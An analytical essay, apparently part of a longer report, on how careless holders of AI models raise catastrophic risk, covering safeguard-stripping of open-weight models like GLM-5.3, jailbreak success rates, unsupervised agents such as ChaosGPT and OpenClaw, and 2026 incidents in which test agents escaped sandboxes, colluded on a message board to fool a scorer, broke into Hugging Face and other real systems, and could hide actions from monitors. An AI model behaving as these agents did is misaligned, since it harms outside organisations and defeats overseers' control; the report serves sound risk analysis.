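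The shape of the distribution of hazard rates affects how much riskier the riskiest holder is likely to be when there are more holders. If hazard rates follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the riskiest of 100 holders is on average about 1.8 times as risky as the riskiest of nine. If they follow a power law with α = 1.5, the riskiest of 100 is typically about five times as risky. Nine observations are far too few to tell these distributions apart, especially when the observations are grades.

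Grading nine companies also reveals little about how common very careless holders are. On the same assumption, each ungraded holder has a 10% chance of being less careful than all nine, so the expected number is about nine of the ninety-one. But the proportion could be much higher. If 28% of all holders were less careful than all nine, a random sample of nine would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

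However, the Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, as measured by a public leaderboard, and their continued investment in new ones, rather than at random. It also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Prominent companies have customers to reassure, regulators watching them and money to spend on safety teams. Holders without these pressures and resources are probably less careful on average, so the formula probably understates the chance that the least careful holder is one of them.

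The framework scores offer some support for this. The five companies that Stelling and colleagues identify as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) average 25%, and the other seven average 15%. However, G42 outscored three of the five, and the scores rate documents rather than behaviour. Mistral's last place on joining the Index is another small piece of evidence, but it could easily be chance, since the formula gives a single newcomer to a group of eight an 11% chance of coming last.

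Suppose each ungraded holder is as careless as the worst of three random draws from the distribution that the nine graded companies came from. The chance that the least careful holder is ungraded then rises from 10% to 25% with one ungraded holder, from 50% to 75% with nine, and from 91% to 97% with ninety-one. With many ungraded holders, the bias barely changes this chance, because the least careful holder was already very likely to be among them. It has a larger effect on the number of very careless holders. About 23 of the ninety-one would be less careful than all nine graded companies, up from about nine.

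The nine companies are not fully independent either. They hire from the same pool of researchers, copy one another's policies, and follow the same laws if they are in the same country. If the nine were only as informative as five independent companies, the chance that one more holder is the least careful would be 17% instead of 10%.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. Grades depend heavily on disclosure, so a bank that runs a downloaded model on an isolated network and publishes nothing about it would get a low grade in the Index, even if it was very careful. Many ungraded holders want a model for routine work and are under no pressure to build a stronger one before a rival does. Most of them have less computing power than the nine companies, and some have much weaker models.

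The formula should therefore count only holders that could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how many there are. Those who stole a model or downloaded it to do harm had different motives for acquiring it than AI companies do, so they are not drawn from the same distribution. Grading more companies would not show how careless these holders are.

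## What remains of a developer's safeguards after the weights are downloaded

Z.ai, which came fifth of nine in the AI Safety Index, took unusual care in releasing its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. They quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

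A developer's checks, like filters and account monitoring, do not apply to a copy on someone else's hardware. Trained refusals come with the weights, but a downloader can remove them.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, the previous version, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how well the model resisted manipulative prompts. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it does on such tests.

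### How often unaltered models refuse

Some open-weight models have no refusals for a downloader to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the safety frameworks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete one of the tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February.

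A refusal rate of zero doesn't prove that a developer was careless, because people who defend computer systems or study diseases make many of the same requests. Claude's refusals also hinder some legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its investigation of the July attack. But the two developers clearly set very different limits on what their models will help with.

The results for GLM-5.3 seem to conflict. The security firm Irregular ran the official version through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, and it refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the same model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that the unaltered model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own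 models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

The most likely explanation is that the two teams made different kinds of request. Anthropic's comparison appears to rest on standard collections of harmful questions, which developers know well and can train a model to refuse. Irregular gave the model long technical jobs, in which each step may look like ordinary security work. A model can therefore refuse the standard questions and still carry out an attack, so a refusal rate means little without a description of the requests tested.

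Even a model that normally refuses may comply when a user tries to manipulate it. Fasano and colleagues tried two simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's refusals. One worked 64% of the time and the other 92%. Neither worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Mindgard, a company that helps organisations defend their AI systems, did the same to Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 over a week. CBS News reports that by the end the model was providing information about chemical weapons and terrorist plots, and that it went on producing such material without further prompting. Mindgard said it had told Moonshot and received no reply. A correction from Moonshot would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

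### What changed when Anthropic altered GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 with weakened refusals. It refused only 6% of harmful requests, and an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14%. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade report, gives GLM-5.3 refusal rates of about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, three public collections of harmful requests. These average about 6%.

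| What Anthropic measured | Unaltered GLM-5.3 | Altered GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | About as often as Anthropic's models | 6% |
| Harmful work in simulated tests | 64% or 92%, depending on how the testers got around the refusals | 100% |
| Scientific ability | Baseline | About the same |
| Cyber ability | Baseline | A few per cent lower on some tests |

ITmedia cautions that the 64%, 92% and 100% come from different test conditions, so they can't be compared directly. The last two rows of the table matter at least as much, because they show that the altered copy remained nearly as capable as the original. If removing the refusals had also ruined the model's abilities, a malicious holder would have gained little.

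When Anthropic compared the original GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the two models scored similarly on two tests. Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and had given it only to selected defenders. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos on both tests are small enough to be chance.

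Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a session in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. In another, GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from publicly known flaws. That took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. All these tests took place in isolated environments, without the defenders who might notice an intruder on a real network.

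Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments distrust open ones. Tom's Hardware points out that closed developers are losing business to cheaper open models and that Anthropic is preparing to go public. The comparison with Claude also favours Anthropic because outsiders cannot alter Claude's weights, so Claude was not tested under the condition in which GLM-5.3 did worst. An altered Claude might refuse as rarely as the altered GLM-5.3. The low refusal rate after alteration is therefore evidence of what happens when a developer publishes weights, and not necessarily that Z.ai trained its model badly.

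Independent testers have confirmed part of Anthropic's account. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's study, and Fasano and colleagues quote its finding that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model Irregular tested completed three of the 13 attack scenarios at least once, which Irregular called its strongest result for an open-weight model. Neither finding concerns the 6% figure, which comes from Anthropic alone. But the weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the measurement, and an exaggerated figure would be easy to expose.

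GLM-5.3 may be worse at finding flaws in code that was not in its training data. In a separate test, Irregular's researchers planted flaws in open-source code for the model to find. Code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. In some of these runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models.

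### The cost of removing refusals

Anthropic put the computing cost of the alteration at about $4,400. According to Tom's Hardware, this was for the smaller Flash version, so the full model may have cost more. Other open-weight models take far less effort to alter. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused.

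Only one person has to pay to alter a model, so the cost matters less than it might seem. If that person publishes the result, everybody else can download a *safeguard-stripped model*, a copy of an open-weight model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of removing its refusals and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so is over 99.99%. If better safety training made this ten times less likely for each person, the overall chance would still be 63%.

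Under the best-shot rule, a single downloader who succeeds is enough to defeat the safeguards, so the developer would have to make removing them too difficult for any of the model's thousands of downloaders.

### What counts of stripped models can show

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped of their safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News later found more than 8,000. Both counts include only models labeled with one popular removal technique. A research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security found that this technique accounts for most, but not all, of the platform's stripped models, so the full number is higher.

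The creator of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. These are his own figures, and he has a reason to stress the models' popularity because he campaigns to keep unrestricted models available.

The number of models mainly reflects how easy they now are to make. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says work that once required a senior specialist at a leading AI company can now be done with a $400 laptop. Many of the 6,000 may be versions of the same few originals, and a model that fits on a cheap laptop is much weaker than GLM-5.3. Someone planning a serious attack needs only one stripped copy of the strongest model available. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that every open-weight model has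 a stripped version, and the tool's author says he stripped Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If they are right, the rise from 600 models to 8,000 has made little difference to a serious attacker.

A download count is even weaker evidence of dangerous use. Estimating the number of dangerous users would require knowing how many people the downloads represent, what share of them intend serious harm, and what share of those could carry it out. Suppose the 13 million downloads came from a million people. If one in 10,000 intends serious harm and one in 100 of those is capable of it, there is one dangerous user. If the shares are one in 1,000 and one in ten, there are 100. Nobody has measured either share, so a more accurate download count would hardly narrow the range.

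The total could also overstate or understate the number of users. One person may download dozens of models, and an automated system may fetch the same file every time it starts. But one downloader can also run a model for thousands of customers or pass copies to friends, and the count omits any capable group that removes a model's safeguards privately.

Evidence of how people actually use stripped models is limited to scattered anecdotes. WXXI News describes X users who said they used them to make pornography, and a member of a chat room supporting Islamic State who claimed to have researched a bombing with an "uncensored" AI. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls was referred to a tool that removes safeguards. None of these reports shows that a stripped model made an attack possible. People may also boast, and careful criminals are unlikely to describe their methods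 online.

Stripped models also have harmless uses. Security researchers use them to simulate attackers, and police may use them to prepare for terrorist attacks. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the consortium, worries less about the information the models give than about how cheerfully they encourage users who propose violence. That danger would be greatest for isolated people, who may have little technical skill, and a test of the models' dangerous knowledge would not detect it.

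### Estimating the worst case before release

If downloaders can remove a model's refusals, a developer has to test a version without them to know how dangerous a release will be. In August 2025 OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-resourced attacker might. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this *malicious fine-tuning*. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

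OpenAI found that the resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level for both fields in the company's safety framework. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

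If even the most dangerous version of a model is not capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, it hardly matters who downloads the model or what they do to it. This worst case is a much better basis for a release decision than the refusal rate of the official version. To measure it, a developer has to do more than Anthropic did when it altered GLM-5.3. Anthropic exposed abilities the model already had but did not train it to acquire more, so GLM-5.3's true worst case may be more dangerous than Anthropic's figures suggest.

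But OpenAI found only the worst version that its own researchers could make in the time they had. A state might spend more, or have data on weapons that OpenAI lacks. Attackers can also keep improving a model for years after release, using training methods and software tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. The developer must estimate the effects of all this before release. The tests also covered only biology and cybersecurity.

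The comparison with other open-weight models also shares a weakness with any judgement by marginal risk, which is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. After GLM-5.3, another company could publish a model with the same cyber abilities and correctly report that it had not advanced the frontier. Open models are also catching up quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts recent ones four to seven months behind closed models. A fixed limit on dangerous ability, like the "High" level in OpenAI's other comparison, avoids the problem of a rising baseline as long as the developer doesn't change the limit.

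Worst-case testing also protects people only if a bad result would stop the release. The results for gpt-oss were reassuring, so the decision to release it was easy. A similar test of GLM-5.3 would have shown that its cyber abilities were close to those of a model Anthropic had kept from the public. Z.ai already knew its model was unusually good at exploiting flaws, and it published the weights after a short delay. It may have judged that defenders would benefit more than attackers. Fasano and colleagues partly acknowledge this possibility when they write that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems.

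Other developers describe their tests in less detail. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company does not release models that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the danger. The value of such assurances depends on whether the testers removed the models' refusals before testing, and on whether the company counts refusals among its ways of reducing the danger.

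### From careful developers to careful users

Suppose two developers publish the weights of equally capable models, one trained to refuse nearly every harmful request and the other not trained to refuse at all. The first developer deserves a better grade for its safeguards, but a malicious downloader can get much the same help from either model. Once weights are public, the risk of deliberate misuse depends more on how careful the people running the models are than on how careful the developers were.

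A developer's safety training still affects people who don't modify the model. A company that installs an open-weight model to answer customers' questions probably wants it to refuse dangerous requests, but may never think to add filters. If the company adds none, whether through indifference or by mistake, the model's original refusals could be the only safeguard. ITmedia advises companies that run their own copies to take more responsibility for maintaining safeguards, because no provider is doing it for them.

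These holders also inherit the model's faults. In another of Irregular's tests, the researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular recommends that organisations test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before they give it more access or autonomy. A developer could correct this fault in a later version, but a holder would have to notice it and install it.

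In the earlier example, 900 holders each have a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe and 100 each have a 5% risk. Suppose the developer's refusals halve the hazard from the 900, who leave them in place, but do nothing about the 100, who remove them. The total hazard then falls by only about 7%. If the 100 were merely inattentive and also left the refusals in place, it would fall by half.

Grading developers does little to show which of these cases is closer to the truth, because the people who download the weights decide whether the model keeps its refusals. A developer's care matters mainly through its decisions before release about what to teach the model, what to leave out of the training data, and whether to publish the weights.

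## How willing holders are to run autonomous agents with little supervision

A model's holder decides whether it keeps refusing harmful requests and how much it may do unsupervised. A chatbot usually causes harm only when somebody acts on its answers, whereas an autonomous agent can send messages, run commands or spend money itself. A holder can therefore be reckless without removing any refusals, by giving an agent wide access and not monitoring it.

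### Access, approval, monitoring and stopping

A cautious holder can limit what an agent can access, require a person to approve its actions, monitor what it does, and make sure someone can stop it. These precautions depend on one another. An agent that can't access anything important needs little approval, and monitoring is useless if nobody acts on an alarm.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. It is based on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and includes no tests of how the agents behave.

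| Precaution | What the documents show | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A sandbox or virtual machine contains the agent | 9 |
| Access | No guardrails documented | 9 |
| Approval | A person confirms sensitive steps, such as editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Approval | A person confirms only high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying | 4 |
| Monitoring | The user can see a detailed record of actions | 10 |
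| Monitoring | No monitoring of use, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Stopping | The user can pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Stopping | No documented way to stop it, although it works unattended | 4 |

Far more developers document a way to stop the agent than document a human check before it acts. This may be because approval takes the user's time at every sensitive step, while a stop button takes none until something goes wrong.

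The agents also differ in how much control they leave to the user. Staufer and colleagues use a scale on which the user directs every step at level 1 and only observes at level 5. Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and agents that control a web browser at levels 4 and 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase and runs in a virtual computer with limited network access. Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, acts on its own once given a request, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox for it. On HubSpot's business platform, actions need approval by default, but customers can set an agent to start automatically when some data changes and to act without approval.

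Some of these differences resemble the gaps in the developers' overall safety grades. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight of their safety questions only for Anthropic's Claude Code. For the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus, they found information on one question each. Like the grades, these counts partly measure how much developers disclose, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check the entries.

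The Index is better evidence about companies that build products than about holders. Nearly all the agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so most of the companies that set an agent's permissions are customers of the model's developer, which could cut them off. The Index also leaves out agents that developers run only internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the leading companies have often not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

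### ChaosGPT

The best-known case of someone deliberately abandoning all these precautions is ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous person set up in April 2023. It ran on Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let a language model plan a task, carry out the steps and react to the results. The person gave it goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance, switched off step-by-step approval and posted videos of its progress. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, saved notes on the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and posted threats on Twitter. It also tried to enlist a second AI agent, which refused. Twitter suspended the account, and the project caused no harm.

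ChaosGPT failed because it had only a search engine, some files and a social media account, and it could not produce a nuclear bomb with those. The models of 2023 were also poor at carrying out long plans. They ran on OpenAI's servers, so the person behind ChaosGPT was a customer whose access OpenAI could have ended.

None of these obstacles came from the person who set the goal. In 2026 a holder could give the same goal to a copy of a much stronger model with its safeguards removed, and no developer could close the account. Whether such an agent could cause a catastrophe depends on what it could reach and on the world's defences. ChaosGPT is evidence only that at least one person was willing to try, apparently for entertainment.

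### OpenClaw and the people who run it

Many more people now run agents with wide access and little supervision, though for ordinary purposes. The most popular program for this is OpenClaw, which the software developer Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. *ИИ-агент или угроза* (2026), a history of the project's security problems in the Russian computer magazine Xakep, reports that Steinberger had AI write the code within weeks and did little testing. OpenClaw became the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code. By February 2026, when Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, more than 250,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it.

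OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through messaging apps. It can read email, browse the web, run commands and work in the background day and night. It needs broad permissions to be useful. According to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*, an intruder who takes over one of these agents gains access to stored passwords, all the files on the machine, logged-in browser sessions, messaging accounts and cryptocurrency wallets.

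The security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for copies of OpenClaw that strangers could reach. It found 40,214 of them at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Of these, 12,812 had flaws that could let an attacker take over the whole computer. Techzine reports that most of the copies were out of date, although the project had fixed the known flaws on 29 January. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* puts the share open to takeover at about 63%, but 12,812 is 32% of 40,214, so the 63% probably refers to a smaller group.

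These figures reflect mistakes rather than malice. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections from the whole internet instead of only from the user's own computer, and thousands of people did not change the setting. A safer default could have protected many of them. The scan does not measure the proportion of careless users, because nobody knows how many people run OpenClaw without exposing it to the internet.

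The recorded harm is modest, and most of it has fallen on users. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed copies to earlier security breaches, though a link does not prove that OpenClaw caused the breach. Xakep describes hundreds of malicious add-ons and programs designed to steal an agent's stored data. Agents can also harm outsiders. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the agent also removed somebody from a waiting list. The damage was trivial, but that person had no say in how the agent was supervised.

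TechRadar reports that Microsoft has advised people not to run OpenClaw on standard personal or work computers and that Chinese authorities have restricted its use in offices, but neither measure prevents a hobbyist from running it at home.

Most OpenClaw users are probably not holders, because OpenClaw sends its requests to Claude Opus by default, although a user can switch to a model on their own machine. Their behaviour is still evidence about holders, because it shows how many people will give an agent their passwords and files for convenience. Switching to a downloaded model would remove the developer's filters and account checks without making the user any more careful.

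The group is also large enough to make rare behaviour likely. If each of the 28,663 addresses belongs to a different person, and one person in 10,000 would repeat the ChaosGPT stunt, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them would do so.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Lax supervision is not confined to hobbyists, and developers' safety grades do not reliably show who runs agents recklessly. The largest known attack by unsupervised agents began inside OpenAI, which had the second-best safety grade of nine developers.

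According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on a sandbox to contain them. Starting on 8 July 2026, agents got past the sandbox and onto the internet. By 13 July they had gained administrator-level control of one of Hugging Face's computing clusters and copied four private code repositories. They had also used an account belonging to a customer of another company. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

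OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in a supposedly separate sandbox, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common purpose in their written reasoning was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The unreleased model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

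OpenAI blames an unusual combination of circumstances. Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced these models. In at least one case a model had earned a reward by copying an answer, which made it more likely to cheat again.

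The sandbox failed and no person approved the agents' actions, but the monitoring had raised alarms before the attack:

- On about 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut the service down and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, then allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July.

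The agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of incident response had not known about the message board or understood its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Staff could have stopped the tests in June, so the decisive failure was that they misjudged how serious the alarms were.

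Most of this account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI had little reason to invent embarrassing details, but it may have left others out.

OpenAI was more careful with its products than with its research. It reports that running the models with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. Customers of ChatGPT Agent have to approve purchases, but a research model with fewer safeguards worked inside the company for days without anyone's approval.

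### Anthropic's three breaches and AISI's 122 runs

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

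The cause was simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and had asked them to break into a fictional target. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, so the models did not have to escape from anything. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's working data. In another case, a model put harmful software online, and it ran on 15 outside systems.

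The three models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real in its written reasoning and kept attacking them. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign about more advanced models but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence.

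Neither Anthropic nor Irregular was monitoring the runs closely enough to notice the breaches at the time. Anthropic lists checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time among the precautions that could have helped. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions either, so without the review the breaches might never have been discovered.

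The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, had a similar incident within days. In ten of 122 cybersecurity test runs with several models, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its filters against cyber misuse switched off, took two. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

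The runs took place from 25 to 28 July, after OpenAI's public disclosure. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). But they were more severe than the institute had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI exists to study such dangers and has no product to sell, so neither ignorance of AI risk nor commercial pressure is enough to explain failures of this kind.

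### Why the incidents do not rank developers

It would be a mistake to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are the least careful developers. The number of incidents a developer reports depends on three things besides luck:

Reported incidents = number of runs × chance of an incident per run × share of incidents found and published

Suppose one developer runs agents a million times, with a one-in-100,000 chance of an incident each time, and finds and publishes every incident. It would report about ten. A second developer runs agents 20,000 times, with a one-in-1,000 chance of an incident each time. It would have about 20 incidents, and if it found and published one in twenty, it would report one. Judged by published incidents, the first developer would look ten times worse, although each of its runs is a hundred times less likely to cause an incident.

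On 22 July Anthropic knew of no breaches of outside organisations by its models, and by 24 July it knew of three. The breaches had happened earlier, and the count rose because the company started looking for them. A developer that never searches its records can therefore keep reporting no known breaches even if its models have broken into other organisations.

The organisations also counted different things.

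| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investigators examined | About 1,300 agent transcripts | 141,006 test runs | 122 test runs |
| Agents or runs involved | 700 agents | 6 runs | 10 runs |
| What counted | Joining the attack on Hugging Face | Breaking into a real organisation's systems | Any unauthorised action on the live internet, even if it failed |
| Who first noticed the attack | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI |

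AISI's rate of about one run in twelve is not directly comparable with Anthropic's rate of about one in 23,500, though it is some 1,900 times as high. AISI's agents never succeeded, so AISI would have had no incidents by Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's total also covers many kinds of tests, while AISI's 122 runs all came from tests in which the problem arose.

A stronger model also makes an incident more likely at a given level of care. An unsecured route to the internet is harmless if the agent cannot find it or do anything with it. AISI ran several models in its tests, and nearly all the unauthorised actions came from Mythos 5. That share could partly reflect how many runs Mythos 5 had, but differences in general standards of care are unlikely to explain it, because AISI ran all the models. The best-graded developers have stronger models, so they face hazards that a less careful rival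 with a weaker model does not yet face.

Victims' reports could make up for a developer's silence, but only if victims know whose agent was involved, which is often difficult to establish. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents in their Index publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and that six present themselves as ordinary web browsers. Some of the suspicious activity on US government websites in 2026 could not be tied to OpenAI with certainty, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*, a Russian report based on NBC News. An individual running a downloaded model would be even harder to identify.

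The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Much more evidence has emerged since. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These notifications make it hard to dismiss the attack on Hugging Face as a single accident, but they provide little evidence about developers that have not searched as thoroughly.

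Incident counts still matter for the total risk. If the first developer in the example ran its agents ten million times, it would have about 100 incidents, compared with the second developer's 20, despite taking more care on each run. A careful company that runs very many capable agents can therefore add more risk than a careless one that runs few.

### Pauses, restarts and a retired model

A developer's response to an incident partly shows whether it is willing to give something up for safety. OpenAI did much more than repair the sandbox. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original research locations. OpenAI had never intended to release this model, so it gave up less than it would have by withdrawing a product, and there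 were no downloaded copies to recall.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 19 August. Besides the attack, OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of cyber ability in its safety framework.

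During this period OpenAI introduced a stricter rule for stopping agents. Automated systems monitor the agents' activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, staff would probably have stopped the test they allowed to continue on 27 June, since they had already found that the suspicious activity was real.

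Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI can afford that, but an indifferent holder who rents chips has a reason to skip the monitoring. Such a holder would also have to build the system and find someone to respond to the alerts.

In September, after the first round of repairs, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites during the summer. In one case, The Insider reports, agents published already public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said further pauses were possible.

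This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The exercise suggests that the pause was useful, but also that OpenAI's defences were still weak two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

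OpenAI says it found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that neither organisation had verified this.

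Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It told the affected organisations four days later. It also invited METR to review the cases and urged other developers to search their own records. Anthropic treats the breaches mainly as an operational failure, so it promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing firms. These measures are a reasonable response to a misconfigured connection, but they do less to stop a model that continues an attack after recognising a real target.

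OpenAI's incidents were larger than Anthropic's and required more repair, so its longer pauses do not prove that it is more careful. The absence of a pause at other developers does not prove indifference either, since a developer that knows of no incident has no obvious reason to pause.

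## Which catastrophes a single careless holder could cause

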